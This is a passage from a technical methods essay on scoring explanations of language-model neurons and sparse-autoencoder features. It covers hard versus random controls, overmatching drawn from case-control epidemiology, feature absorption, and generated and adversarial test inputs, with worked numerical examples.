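| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |

The score fell most for Gemma-2-9B with Qwen as the explainer, from 0.833 to 0.675. The scorer ranked a case above a random control about five times in six, but above a hard control about two times in three. Since guessing gives 0.5, the explanations lost almost half their advantage over guessing.

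The paper also scored the 100 features in each SAE whose removal most damaged the language model's predictions. It repeated the tests on "bypass" SAEs, whose training data left out the single direction along which the model's activations vary most. It reports 64 average scores with each kind of control, and 63 of them are lower with hard controls. The exception is the score for the 100 most important features of the ordinary Qwen-2.5-7B SAE when Mistral wrote the explanations, which rose from 0.586 to 0.625. When Qwen wrote them, the score for the same features fell from 0.521 to 0.509. None of these four scores is far above guessing, so hard controls had little room to lower them, and the rise may be due to chance.

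Some false positives among the hard controls may have come from the design of the SAEs, which allow at most 64 features to be active on a token and set weaker ones to zero. On an excerpt chosen because a similar feature fires, the feature under test could be inactive only because 64 others were stronger. The explanation would then be wrong about the activation but might still be right about the content the feature represents.

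### Whether SAEs keep their order

Even if hard controls lower almost every score, random controls would be good enough for choosing between SAEs if both kinds ranked the SAEs in the same order. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* allows 32 comparisons between an ordinary SAE and a bypass SAE for the same model. The same SAE scores higher under both kinds of control in 24 of them, the order reverses in six, and the SAEs tie under one kind of control in the other two.

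In all six reversals, the SAEs are within 0.024 of each other on hard controls, so the new order may not mean much. But two of the reversals, both with Mistral explaining, also removed an advantage that had looked real. For the most important Qwen-2.5-7B features, the bypass SAE went from 0.113 ahead on random controls (95% interval 0.064 to 0.158) to 0.004 behind on hard controls. For the most important GPT-2 features, it went from 0.049 ahead (0.008 to 0.092) to 0.010 behind.

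Hard controls can also widen a gap. For the most important Llama-3.1-8B features, when Qwen wrote the explanations, the ordinary SAE was ahead by 0.093 on random controls and by 0.181 on hard controls.

The ranking of the language models changes too. In the table's results with Qwen as the explainer, Gemma-2-9B scores highest on random controls and GPT-2 second lowest, but GPT-2 is slightly ahead on hard controls. This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-2's features have better explanations. Each SAE's hard controls came from similar features in the same SAE, and the Gemma-2-9B SAE has 14,336 features while GPT-2's has 3,072. A larger SAE may contain closer neighbours, which would make its test harder. Researchers comparing SAEs could avoid this problem by choosing controls independently of the SAE, such as by text embedding.

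Small differences between SAEs were already doubtful with random controls. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that the best-scoring SAE design depended on the scoring method.

### Near misses in the running example

In the running example, the explanation fits 90 of the 100 activating contexts and 9,999 of the 999,900 silent ones. Suppose a keyword search picks out 20,000 of the silent contexts as near misses, including 9,000 of the 9,999 false positives.

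| Silent contexts | Number | Explanation fits | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 20,000 | 9,000 | 45% | 0.725 |
| All others | 979,900 | 999 | 0.10% | 0.949 |
| All silent contexts | 999,900 | 9,999 | 1% | 0.945 |

The same explanation of the same neuron has an expected balanced accuracy of 0.945 with random controls and 0.725 with near misses. Both are correct for the contexts they cover. To get the rate for all silent contexts, the researcher weights each group's rate by the group's share of them, which is inverse weighting applied to two groups:

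0.0200 × 0.45 + 0.9800 × 0.00102 = 0.0090 + 0.0010 = 0.0100

AUROC is also an average across the groups of controls, weighted by each group's share, because a randomly chosen control comes from each group with probability equal to that share. A random test can therefore hide a serious weakness. If the hard contexts for a typical Gemma-2-9B feature made up 2% of its silent contexts, their AUROC of 0.675 would lower the score on random controls by only about 0.003.

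Dividing the controls between the two groups also gives a better estimate of precision across the whole corpus. Suppose the researcher labels 50 near misses and 50 other silent contexts. On average, the explanation fits 22.5 of the near misses. There is a 95% chance that it fits none of the other 50, and her corrected precision will then usually be between about 0.8% and 1.4%. The true value is 0.89%. With 100 random controls, she would have a 37% chance of finding no false positives and estimating the precision at 100%. She still needs the 50 other contexts because a tenth of the false positives are outside the near misses, and in another example most of them could be.

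The correction works only if the researcher knows how many silent contexts count as near misses. She can count them by running a keyword search or applying a fixed cut-off on embedding similarity across the whole corpus. If she instead takes the 50 silent contexts closest to the cases, her false-positive rate applies only to those 50, and weighting cannot extend it to the rest.

Without the correction, a score from matched controls can be as misleading about the corpus as a score from easy ones. If she assumed that the near misses' false-positive rate of 45% applied to the whole corpus, she would calculate a precision of 0.02%, about 45 times too low.

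An explanation can score better on near misses without scoring better on the whole corpus, so a matched score is not just a stricter version of the random one. For example, suppose a second explanation fits the same 90 cases, 4,000 of the near misses and 30,000 of the other silent contexts.

| | Original explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False positives among near misses | 9,000 | 4,000 |
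| False positives among other silent contexts | 999 | 30,000 |
| Balanced accuracy, near misses | 0.725 | 0.850 |
| Balanced accuracy, random controls | 0.945 | 0.933 |
| Precision in the corpus | 0.89% | 0.26% |

The second explanation is better than the original at telling the cases from near misses but worse at predicting the neuron's activity across the corpus. A researcher who wants to know whether the neuron separates threats from other angry messages should use near misses, and may prefer the second explanation. The original is the better choice for predicting when the neuron fires in ordinary text, which should be judged using the rate for the whole corpus.

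A score on matched controls therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how she chose the controls, which rival explanation they were meant to rule out, and what share they represent of the contexts where the neuron is silent. Closer matching doesn't always improve the test, because controls that are too similar to the cases may no longer differ from them in the feature that the explanation describes.

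## Overmatching

Overmatching is epidemiologists' term for choosing controls that resemble the cases so closely that the comparison hides or distorts the difference under study. Mansournia, Jewell and Greenland (2018) write in *Case–control matching* that it can bias the result, waste data, or take more effort than it saves. Overmatching is hard to notice in tests of neuron explanations because a low score could come from either overmatched controls or a bad explanation.

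### Three kinds of overmatching

The most serious kind of overmatching is matching on something the exposure affects. Mansournia and colleagues give the example of a study of deaths before birth, where the control for each death is the next surviving birth at the same hospital. Some conditions in pregnancy influence which hospital a woman goes to, and the hospital influences the risk of death. Comparing births at the same hospital leaves out any part of a condition's effect that comes through the choice of hospital. Investigators can correct this with weights if they know how many births each hospital had on each date, but they often lack reliable figures.

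Matching on a close correlate of the exposure wastes data if the correlate has little effect on the disease. Siblings tend to eat similar food, so a study of diet that uses siblings as controls has few differences in diet to compare. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in western Kenya, calls this kind of matching "overmatching".

Close matches can also take a long time to find. Investigators could often get a more precise result by spending that time on a larger number of looser matches.

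*Removal of radiation dose response effects* (Marsh, Hutton and Binks, 2002) describes a case from the Sellafield nuclear reprocessing plant in England. Cohort studies had found a significant association between leukaemia and workers' cumulative radiation dose, but a matched case-control study contradicted them. That study had matched workers on factors including the date they joined the industry. Doses had fallen over the years, so workers in the same matched set had broadly similar doses. Marsh and colleagues suggest that overmatching was a cause of the contradiction.

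Radiation can't change the date someone started work, so the main effect of this matching should have been to waste data. It could also have biased the result if the recorded doses contained errors, because errors account for more of the recorded difference between two workers when their true doses are similar.

### Why the analysis must adjust for matching

*Analysis of matched case-control studies* (Pearce, 2016) uses a hypothetical population of about 200,000 people in which an exposure doubles the odds of a disease among both young and old. Young people are exposed more often but fall ill less often, so the exposure seems slightly protective to anyone who ignores age.

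| Data | Odds ratio, ignoring age | Odds ratio, adjusted for age |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 0.86 | 2.00 |
| 390 cases, 390 random controls | 0.86 | 2.00 |
| 390 cases, 390 age-matched controls | 1.68 | 2.00 |

Matching on age does not make the unadjusted odds ratio correct, and it adds another bias because controls with the same ages as the cases also tend to have similar exposures. *Bias in matched case-control studies* notes that this added bias is always towards an odds ratio of 1, which means no association. Comparing cases with controls in the same age group removes both problems. Pearce adds that investigators don't have to keep each case paired with its own control, since grouping everyone of similar age works at least as well here.

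Balanced accuracy and AUROC usually pool all the controls without any such adjustment. In the running example, suppose the explanation is "days of the week" and 8,000 of the 10,089 contexts that mention a day come from timetables. Another 2,000 timetable contexts don't mention a day. Suppose also that the type of document has no effect of its own on the neuron, which fires on the same share of day contexts in timetables as elsewhere. A researcher takes all 100 cases and matches each with a silent context from the same type of document.

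| Document type | Cases | Silent contexts | Share of silent contexts that fit | Matched controls expected to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timetables | 71 | 9,929 | 80% | 57 of 71 |
| Everything else | 29 | 989,971 | 0.2% | 0.06 of 29 |

The explanation fits 57% of the matched controls, compared with 1% of random ones. Switching from random to matched controls therefore lowers balanced accuracy from 0.945 to 0.67 and the odds ratio from 891 to about 7. The explanation is no worse than before, because the true odds ratio within each type of document is still 891.

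Weighting each type of document by its share of the silent contexts, as with near misses, brings the expected false-positive rate back to 1%. The matched sample is better than a random one for estimating precision because it contains more false positives. It is worse for estimating the odds ratio because the explanation fits both the case and the control in most of the timetable pairs.

### Matching on the network's own activations

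For a neuron, the equivalent of the hospital is anything in the network that the concept affects and that in turn affects the neuron. Suppose 10,000 of 1,000,000 contexts mention a day of the week. A feature in an early layer is active on 9,000 of these and on 1,000 of the others. A neuron in a later layer fires on a random half of the contexts where that feature is active, and on no others.

| Controls | Cases that mention a day | Controls that mention a day | Odds ratio |
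|---|---|---|---|
| All silent contexts | 90% | 0.6% | 1,619 |
| Silent contexts where the early feature is active | 90% | 90% | 1 |

Matching on the early feature makes a strong association disappear. Weighting can't restore it, because the early feature is active in every case, so no context where it is inactive can serve as a control. The matched comparison can show whether mentioning a day makes any difference to the neuron once the early feature's activity is fixed, but it can't show whether the neuron responds to days of the week.

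A researcher could accidentally overmatch by choosing controls whose activations in the tested model closely resemble those of the cases. Matching on properties of the text, or with a separate embedding model, avoids using the tested model's own response to the concept.

### Matching on the explanation itself

The extreme form of overmatching is choosing controls because the explanation fits them. Suppose the researcher in the running example draws all her controls from the 9,999 silent contexts that fit her explanation. The false-positive rate is then 100% by construction, as with the test set built from a keyword search, and balanced accuracy is 0.45. A much better explanation that fitted the same 90 cases but only ten silent contexts would have a precision of 90% instead of 0.89%, yet its balanced accuracy would also be 0.45 if it were tested on its own ten false positives.

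If only some controls come from the contexts that fit, the score depends on the proportion the researcher chooses. Balanced accuracy is 0.70 if half the controls come from those contexts and 0.90 if a tenth do.

A researcher who uses the false positives to improve an explanation can't also use them to compare the old and new explanations fairly, because they all match the old explanation but may not all match the new one. She should compare the two on controls that she chose without using either explanation.

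Requiring very close matches can also exclude good explanations from a test. If a feature fires on every occurrence of "Thursday" and on nothing else, no context where it is inactive contains the word. A pipeline that requires controls with the same token would drop the feature, even though "the word 'Thursday'" describes it perfectly.

### Activations just below the threshold

Some controls contain the concept and activate the unit, but not quite strongly enough to count as cases. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Boltz-1 is an open model that predicts the structure of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. Each position in the chain is called a residue. Jedryszek and Crook count a feature as firing on a residue when its activation reaches 60% of its maximum, but also report some results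 at 30%. The table shows the precision of four explanations that name only a type of amino acid.

| Explanation | Precision at 60% threshold | Precision at 30% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tyrosine | 4.4% | 75% |
| Phenylalanine | 6.8% | 46% |
| Cysteine | 8.1% | 15% |
| Histidine | 0.3% | 4% |

If a researcher used the 60% threshold and took silent tyrosines as controls for the tyrosine feature, about three-quarters of these controls would count as activating at the lower threshold. Most of the false positives would therefore depend on her choice of threshold. For the histidine feature, only about 4% of the silent histidines would count as activating at the lower threshold. The label "histidine" is too broad for this feature, which seems to respond to histidine in a particular three-residue pattern found in enzymes called kinases. It fired on nine of the 23 occurrences of this pattern in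 the data.

Lowering the threshold can never reduce precision, so a rise alone doesn't show that an explanation is right. The weaker activations also have to fit the explanation. At 15% of their maximum, one feature fires on half of all leucines and another on half of all glutamines. But 67% of the first feature's activations at that level are on leucine, while only 8% of the second's are on glutamine, so only the leucine explanation still describes most of what activates its feature.

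### Controls with the wrong label

A scorer is more likely to make mistakes on controls that closely resemble the cases. If it wrongly accepts 20% of them, even a perfect explanation can't get a balanced accuracy above 0.90. To check for this, researchers can ask people to relabel the apparent false positives. If people agree that the concept is absent, the scorer made the error. If they disagree, the explanation may be too vague about where the concept ends, which is a weakness in the explanation itself.

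The activation label can be wrong too. Jedryszek and Crook used an intruder test like the one Paulo and Belrose developed, in which a language model tries to pick the one sample out of five that doesn't activate the feature. In 5.8% of 5,640 trials, the feature fired somewhere in the supposed intruder. Excluding these trials lowered average accuracy only from 34.3% to 34.0%. But one feature fired in the supposed intruder in 22 of its 24 trials, so its score meant little.

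The study also shows that the same match can be fair for one feature and too close for another. In 150 trials, the intruder and the four genuine samples had the same most common highlighted amino acid. The language model was right in 15% of these trials, below the 20% expected from guessing, and in 35% of the other trials for the same features.

One feature in the study fires on 98% of tryptophans. If the intruder also has its tryptophans highlighted, the language model has no difference to find, so failure is an artefact of the matching. Other features fire on cysteines that help hold a zinc atom. An intruder with ordinary cysteines is a fair control for these because the surrounding residues differ. Failure then means the language model didn't detect the difference. Jedryszek and Crook recommend intruders with matching amino acids for tests of whether a feature's context is recognisable.

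### Feature absorption

Sometimes an SAE feature doesn't fire on some examples of its concept because a narrower feature fires on them instead. This is called feature absorption, and Zhang and Wang list it among the tests in SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs.

Absorption can arise because training encourages an SAE to activate few features at a time. Suppose one feature represents days of the week and another represents Thursday. Since every Thursday is a day of the week, the SAE can add the general feature's direction to the Thursday feature's direction and leave the general feature inactive on Thursdays. It then rebuilds the same activations with one active feature instead of two.

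If the general feature still fires on the other six days, the only silent contexts that mention a day are those about Thursday. The explanation "days of the week" has a false-positive rate of 100% on these controls, because the feature fires on none of them. But if all seven days are equally common, the explanation's precision is 86%.

If the claim is about the feature, the failure is real, because "days of the week except Thursday" would predict the feature's activations better. If the claim is about what the network represents, the low score is misleading, because the SAE still adds the "day of the week" direction whenever the Thursday feature fires. A researcher who ignored the Thursday feature could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't treat Thursday as a day.

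Some hard controls are especially likely to include excerpts affected by absorption. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used excerpts on which a feature with a similar decoder direction fired. A feature that has absorbed part of a general feature's role will often have a decoder direction similar to the general feature's, because it includes that direction. If the general and specific parts are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between the two features' directions is 0.71.

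A researcher can test for absorption by counting the general feature as active whenever either feature fires. In the example, this raises precision from 86% to 100%. The researcher also has to check that the narrower feature's activations fit the explanation, because adding any second feature can raise precision but never lower it.

Absorption doesn't explain every gap of this kind. Huang and colleagues tested a "days of the week" neuron that also missed a sentence about Thursday. It was an ordinary neuron, not an SAE feature, so the pressure to use few active features doesn't explain the miss.

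### Matching features instead of inputs

Jedryszek and Crook encountered a related problem when they tested whether stable features, which reappear when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start, are easier to interpret. They first compared the most and least stable features after matching them on how often they fired, and found no difference. The matching had put both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no feature had a clear interpretation, so one group could hardly do better than the other.

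They then sampled features that fired less often. The table shows how many passed the intruder test, with an accuracy of at least 50%.

| Features | Tested | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 17 | 9 | 53% |
| Less stable | 124 | 8 | 6.5% |

Unlike the other examples in this section, this one matched features rather than the inputs for testing one feature. The first result may also have been correct for the features it covered. In a separate analysis that used known biological labels, stability made no difference among the fifth of features that fired most often. But it would have been a mistake to apply the first result to all features.

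The later comparison probably exaggerates the overall benefit of stability, because Jedryszek and Crook acknowledge choosing the lower band knowing that stability helped there. Researchers who match features on frequency can avoid both problems by covering the whole range and reporting each band separately.

### Telling overmatching from a real failure

A useful test for overmatching is to loosen the match in steps and score at least two explanations at each step. Suppose a second, narrower explanation fits the same 90 cases as the explanation in the running example, but only 100 of the silent contexts that the original fits. All 100 are among the 20,000 near misses from the earlier keyword search. The table shows each explanation's balanced accuracy as the match becomes closer.

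| Controls | Number available | Original explanation | Narrower explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All silent contexts | 999,900 | 0.945 | 0.950 | 0.005 |
| Near misses | 20,000 | 0.725 | 0.948 | 0.223 |
| Closest matches | 200 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.200 |
| Contexts that fit both | 100 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0 |

Random controls hardly distinguish the two explanations, while near misses show that the narrower one is much better. The original explanation fits 180 of the 200 closest matches and the narrower one fits 100, so both scores fall. When every control fits both explanations, their scores no longer differ. Closer matching is useful as long as it helps separate rival explanations. If it lowers all the scores and brings them together, the controls are probably matched too closely.

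The original explanation already does badly across 20,000 near misses, so overmatching can't be the whole reason for its low scores. The narrower explanation does badly only on the closest matches, which make up 0.02% of the silent contexts. Its 100 false positives are still mistakes, and they reduce its precision to 47%, but its score of 0.70 on those 200 contexts is weak evidence of how it does on the rest of the corpus.

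When controls match the cases in several respects, the researcher can also drop one requirement at a time. If the score recovers only when she stops matching on the model's internal activations, the concept may affect the neuron through those activations. If it recovers when she stops requiring the same token, the neuron may respond to the token in any context, or the token may itself be the concept. She can distinguish these two possibilities by reading contexts where the token appears but the neuron is inactive.

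Another check is to run the same test on units whose meaning is already known. Jedryszek and Crook did this with 20 features that each detect one amino acid. The language model's accuracy on them was only 17%, about the same as guessing, because its answers were limited to 16 tokens and the program reading them often failed. Raising the limit to 512 tokens increased accuracy to 97%. They had run the check only because almost every feature in an early trial had scored close to chance, as features with no clear meaning would.

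## Generated and adversarial controls

A corpus may not contain the inputs needed to test a hypothesis. Suppose a researcher suspects that a neuron explained as "days of the week" also fires on the names of months, but only in railway timetables, and none of her million contexts is a timetable that lists months. She can write such timetables herself, or have a language model write a hundred. She doesn't need to label them, since she knows what she wrote or asked for. But she can't use them to estimate how often the neuron fires on ordinary text, because generated inputs are not a sample of the corpus.

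Some generated inputs are additional examples of the concept. Others are adversarial controls, which a person or program writes or searches for in order to make the explanation fail.

### Images made from an explanation

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) scores explanations of neurons in image models without labelled photographs of the concept. A text-to-image model makes pictures from the explanation, and the researchers run these through the network along with a control set of ordinary photographs, usually a balanced selection from the classes the network learned to recognise. One score is the chance that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a control photograph does. The other is the difference in mean activation between the generated pictures and the controls, divided by the standard deviation of the activations on the controls.

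CoSy's first score is an AUC that groups inputs by concept and ranks them by activation. The usual AUROC for explanations groups inputs by activation and ranks them by how well they fit the explanation. CoSy's score therefore penalizes overly broad explanations much more. In the running example, only 0.9% of the contexts that fit the explanation activate the neuron. If generated contexts activated it at the same rate, and activation were simply on or off, CoSy's score would be 0.504, compared with an AUROC of 0.945.

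The concept pictures are synthetic and the controls are photographs, so a neuron that responded to the look of synthetic images would score well with any explanation. Kopf and colleagues checked for this using output neurons, each of which stands for a known class. Across four networks, synthetic pictures of a class activated its neuron only slightly more than photographs of it did. For ResNet18, the average AUC was 0.98 when the explanation was the correct class and 0.47 when it was a random one. If a synthetic look were enough to activate these neurons, the random explanations would have scored well above 0.5, though hidden neurons could still behave differently.

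Oikarinen and colleagues object that scores based on generated inputs favour explanations that are too narrow. The generated pictures are known to contain the concept, but the control photographs are unlabelled and some may contain it too, so researchers can only use scores that don't need those labels. Suppose a neuron fires on all pets and nothing else, and 10% of the control photographs show pets. Pictures generated from "dog" and from "pet" all activate the neuron, so both explanations get an AUC of 0.95. In the missing-labels test, which imitates explanations that are too narrow, this kind of AUC detected the problem for only 53% of units, and the mean activation difference detected it for 60%. Both scores detected explanations that were too broad more than 99% of the time.

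The researcher can cover this weakness by also checking how many of the neuron's activating photographs fit the explanation. "Dog" would miss the cats.

### Two test sets for two claims

Huang and colleagues already combined these two checks for language models in 2023, using generated sentences to test "fires on X" and activating text from a corpus to test "fires only on X". Their 300 explanations all had high simulation scores, but their average F1-score was only 0.56. When they paired explanations with random neurons, the average was zero, so the explanations carried some information. But within this high-scoring group, the simulation score did not predict which explanations were better, as its correlation with the F1-score was −0.1.

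An explanation can score well in simulation on random excerpts but badly on sentences generated from the explanation, because random excerpts seldom contain text that fits the explanation but doesn't activate the neuron, while generated sentences often do. For example, suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Hardly any random excerpts mention 2001, but about half of the generated sentences would.

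Invalid sentences are unlikely to explain the low scores, since Huang and colleagues checked the generated sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the faulty or ambiguous ones. Their threshold may have contributed, because they counted any activation above zero as firing, while the explanations came from each neuron's strongest activations. An explanation could be right about strong activations but miss very weak ones, which would lower its recall.

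### Lookalikes of activating text

Generated sentences usually test a feature and its explanation together. If the feature doesn't activate, the explanation may be wrong, or the feature may respond to its concept only some of the time. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate these possibilities by leaving out the explanation. They give a language model 15 short excerpts that activate a feature, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for new texts with the same traits. The feature's "sensitivity" is the share of ten new texts that activate it. Unlike sensitivity in medicine, which is recall, this measure is closer to precision, computed on generated text.

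Tian and colleagues applied the test to 2,061 features from an SAE with about a million features. Most did well. But of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less and eight at zero. For three of those eight, the generated passages began with the words meant to activate the feature, so a lack of preceding text may explain their zero sensitivity.

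A feature that fires on none of the ten texts may still fire on others like them. If the ten texts were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on its firing rate would be 26%. Even a rate of 26% would be poor for a feature with a high interpretability score, whose activating examples evidently had a recognisable pattern.

The generated texts might have failed to activate a feature because the language model imitated its activating excerpts badly. To check, annotators compared new texts with the excerpts without knowing where the new texts came from. They rated 79% of the 62 failed texts "indistinguishable" from the excerpts, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts. They rated all 16 texts written for other features "unrelated" or "weakly related". As far as readers can tell, then, most of the failures were due to the features rather than bad imitation. A feature could still depend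 on some regularity in the excerpts that neither the language model nor the annotators noticed.

Sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from an average of 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Feature absorption is one possible reason, since a larger SAE has more specific features that can fire in place of a general one. Tian and colleagues excluded from this comparison features with fewer than 15 activating excerpts and features that often stopped firing when they shortened the excerpts. These rules removed 51% of the features they examined in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest. The trend remained when they varied the second rule and when they adjusted for how often features fire.

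### Training an explainer on generated text

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use generated text to train a language model to explain features. This explainer receives a feature's decoder direction instead of example texts, and first learns to imitate explanations from Neuronpedia. It then writes several candidate explanations for each new feature. Another language model writes texts that fit each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. The explainer then learns to prefer the best candidate to one that scored clearly lower, where possible the highest-scoring of those. He, Zhao and colleagues call these lower-scoring candidates "hard negatives", but they are explanations rather than inputs, so they are not controls in the usual sense.

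The table shows results for two layers of the language model Gemma-2-9B. Generative accuracy measures how well a language model can use an explanation to write text that activates the feature. The input score measures how accurately the explanation describes the inputs that activate the feature.

| Source of explanation | Generative accuracy, first layer | Generative accuracy, second layer | Input score, first layer | Input score, second layer |
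|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default | 21.0 | 27.8 | 62.7 | 70.3 |
| Neuronpedia with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 49.4 | 71.3 | 86.3 |
| Neuronpedia with GPT-5 | 38.9 | 49.3 | 77.0 | 86.3 |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1 | 54.5 | 77.3 | 84.3 |

SAEExplainer had the highest generative accuracy in all six layers that He and colleagues tested across three language models, and the highest input score in five. On Gemma-2-9B, it clearly led only in generative accuracy, which is close to what its training rewarded.

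The reward has two weaknesses as a test of an explanation. Because it takes the highest activation, an explanation can score well if just one text activates the feature. If only 20% of the texts that fit an explanation activate the feature, ten texts still have an 89% chance of including one that does. The reward also doesn't use any texts that fall outside the explanation, so it can't penalise an explanation for being too narrow. In one published example, the feature's maximum activation is listed as 80.6. SAEExplainer's explanation names the Dart programming language, two of its libraries and several programming terms, and a sentence containing most of these produced an activation of 135.5. The default Neuronpedia explanation, about coding syntax and web development, led to a sentence with an activation of zero. The default is evidently too broad, but the high activation doesn't show that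 the new explanation covers everything that activates the feature.

### Activation coverage and boundary rejection

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, score an explanation using prompts that fit it and prompts that fall just outside it. Their agent, DAFI, writes the explanation, and a language model then writes both sets of prompts from it. Activation coverage is the share of the fitting prompts that activate the feature. Boundary rejection, which builds on Ma and colleagues' work with closely matched negative sentences, is the share of the prompts on neighbouring subjects that leave the feature inactive.

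DAFI takes the harmonic mean of coverage and boundary rejection, so a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on the other. If a feature activated on every prompt in both sets, coverage would be 1 but the combined score would be 0. On 100 features, DAFI averaged 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent called SAGE. Across 250 features, revising the explanations raised coverage from 0.866 to 0.941 and boundary rejection from 0.802 to 0.926.

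Boundary prompts can expose explanations that are too narrow, which CoSy tends to miss. For the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", a language model given only "'stop' after 'don't'" might well include "won't stop" among its boundary prompts. The feature would fire, and boundary rejection would fall. But this works only if the language model generates the missing case. For Zhang and Wang's feature, which fires on both Socrates and Los Angeles, boundary prompts for "mentions of Socrates" would probably be about Plato or Aristotle, and the explanation could get a perfect score on both measures. Searching a corpus for activating text is more likely to find the second trigger.

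DAFI's improvement over successive rounds is also hard to interpret. When a score is low, the agent can revise the explanation and write new prompts to test it, and it keeps the best of up to ten rounds. Some of the gain could come from easier prompts or from luck. To measure the improvement in the explanations alone, researchers would have to score the first and last versions on the same prompts, which the agent must never have used.

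### Trigger words in "reasoning features"

Several research groups have looked for SAE features that represent reasoning by comparing text that contains step-by-step reasoning with text that doesn't. The two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary, since reasoning uses words like "wait" and "let" more often. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the word-insertion test described under matched controls, which checks whether such words alone activate the features.

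One study covered 22 combinations of language model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each, the researchers took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. For each feature, they found the tokens and short phrases in the reasoning text that activated it most strongly. They then inserted a few of these into web text and compared the feature's activations before and after.

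Depending on the combination, the insertions raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features by at least 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect. In the 14 combinations that Ma and colleagues report in most detail, 23% to 66% of features showed a large effect, which they define as at least 0.8 standard deviations. They classified each feature by the strongest result among several ways of inserting the words, which makes a high share more likely. Still, a few words evidently account for at least part of the activation of most of these features.

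Ma and colleagues then gave the features that passed a harder test. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what each feature might detect and wrote two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that activated the feature to more than half of its maximum activation on the reasoning samples. The other was a paraphrase of activating text that kept the reasoning but reduced the activation to below 5% of that maximum. The model had up to ten rounds to find three of each. Ma and colleagues tested 248 features this way and judged none to be a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to the formal style of textbook explanations.

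Every feature failed, but the test may be too strict for any feature to pass. Few explanations of any kind would survive ten rounds of attempts to break them if three failures in each direction were enough to reject them. Running the same search on features with a well-established meaning would show how strict the test is. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this kind of comparison, so reasoning could still be spread across many features, or one feature could respond to both reasoning and its typical vocabulary.

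### What one counterexample proves

"This neuron fires only on X" is a worst-case claim about every input in some set, so a single exception refutes it. "90% of the inputs that activate this neuron contain X" is an average-case claim about a particular population, so exceptions are expected and don't refute it.

In the running example, ten contexts activate the neuron without fitting the explanation. An adversarial search that finds one of them refutes "only X". Finding one would refute the claim just as well if there were 10,000 such contexts, so a single counterexample can't be used to estimate recall. Neither can the number of counterexamples found, because 50 of them may be variants of the same rare sentence, and a search that runs twice as long will usually find more.

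A feature can fail the insertion test and still have a good average-case explanation. Suppose a feature fires whenever the word "wait" appears, and 95% of the contexts containing "wait" in some corpus are reasoning. Inserting "wait" into a recipe also activates the feature, so it doesn't respond only to reasoning. The explanation "reasoning" still has 95% recall on that corpus, but it is wrong about what the feature responds to, for the same reason that "mentions of Paris" is wrong for a neuron that fires on French.

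The researcher has to return to the corpus to turn a counterexample into a rate. She can identify what similar counterexamples share, such as the word "wait", and count how often that pattern occurs without the concept. If such cases account for 5% of activations, she has an average-case result and a better explanation. If they never occur in the corpus, the original recall still holds there.

The researcher often doesn't need an adversarial search to find exceptions to "only X" within the corpus, because she already has the neuron's activations on every context and can read the ones that activate it. In the running example, reading ten of the 100 activating contexts at random gives her a 67% chance of finding an exception, and reading all of them gives her the exact recall. Adversarial inputs are most useful for testing the explanation on text that isn't in the corpus.

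### When the search finds nothing

The more likely a search is to find an exception if one exists, the stronger the evidence a failed search provides that there are none. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an explanation has an exception. A failed search lowers that probability to 9% if the search finds existing exceptions 90% of the time, but only to 47% if it finds them 10% of the time.

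A search over every possible token can miss inputs that activate a feature if it tests the tokens in only one context. DAFI can test a feature by inserting every token in Gemma's vocabulary into a short template. For one feature, Liu and colleagues tried all 255,994 tokens with nothing before them except the usual start-of-text marker, and none activated it. When they put the word "Despite" before each token, 39 did.

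A failed adversarial search doesn't give the kind of upper limit that random controls do. The rule of three doesn't apply to 300 unsuccessful inputs from a language model, because they aren't a random sample of any population the researcher wants to describe.

A researcher can estimate how well her search finds exceptions by running it on units whose exceptions are already known. For example, she could give it Zhang and Wang's feature with the explanation "mentions of Socrates" and see whether it finds Los Angeles. If the search misses most of the known exceptions, its failure to find any for a new unit is weak evidence that none exist.

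### Unnatural inputs and the reply from safety

Some counterexamples are inputs that nobody would ordinarily write. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) used a program to search for single-token changes that would switch a chosen SAE feature on or off. In the main experiment, on Gemma-2-9B, the search succeeded for more than 60% of the selected features, and for about 90% when the aim was to switch a feature off. When a language model instead replaced one word with a synonym, none of the replacements switched a selected feature on or off across five SAEs.

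The comparison is informative only for switching features off. In the synonym test, the features to be switched on were those with the lowest activations. The adversarial search also consistently failed to activate such features, probably because many of them never fire on any input. Synonyms did change about 30% of the set of most active features, but not the ones that Li and colleagues had singled out.

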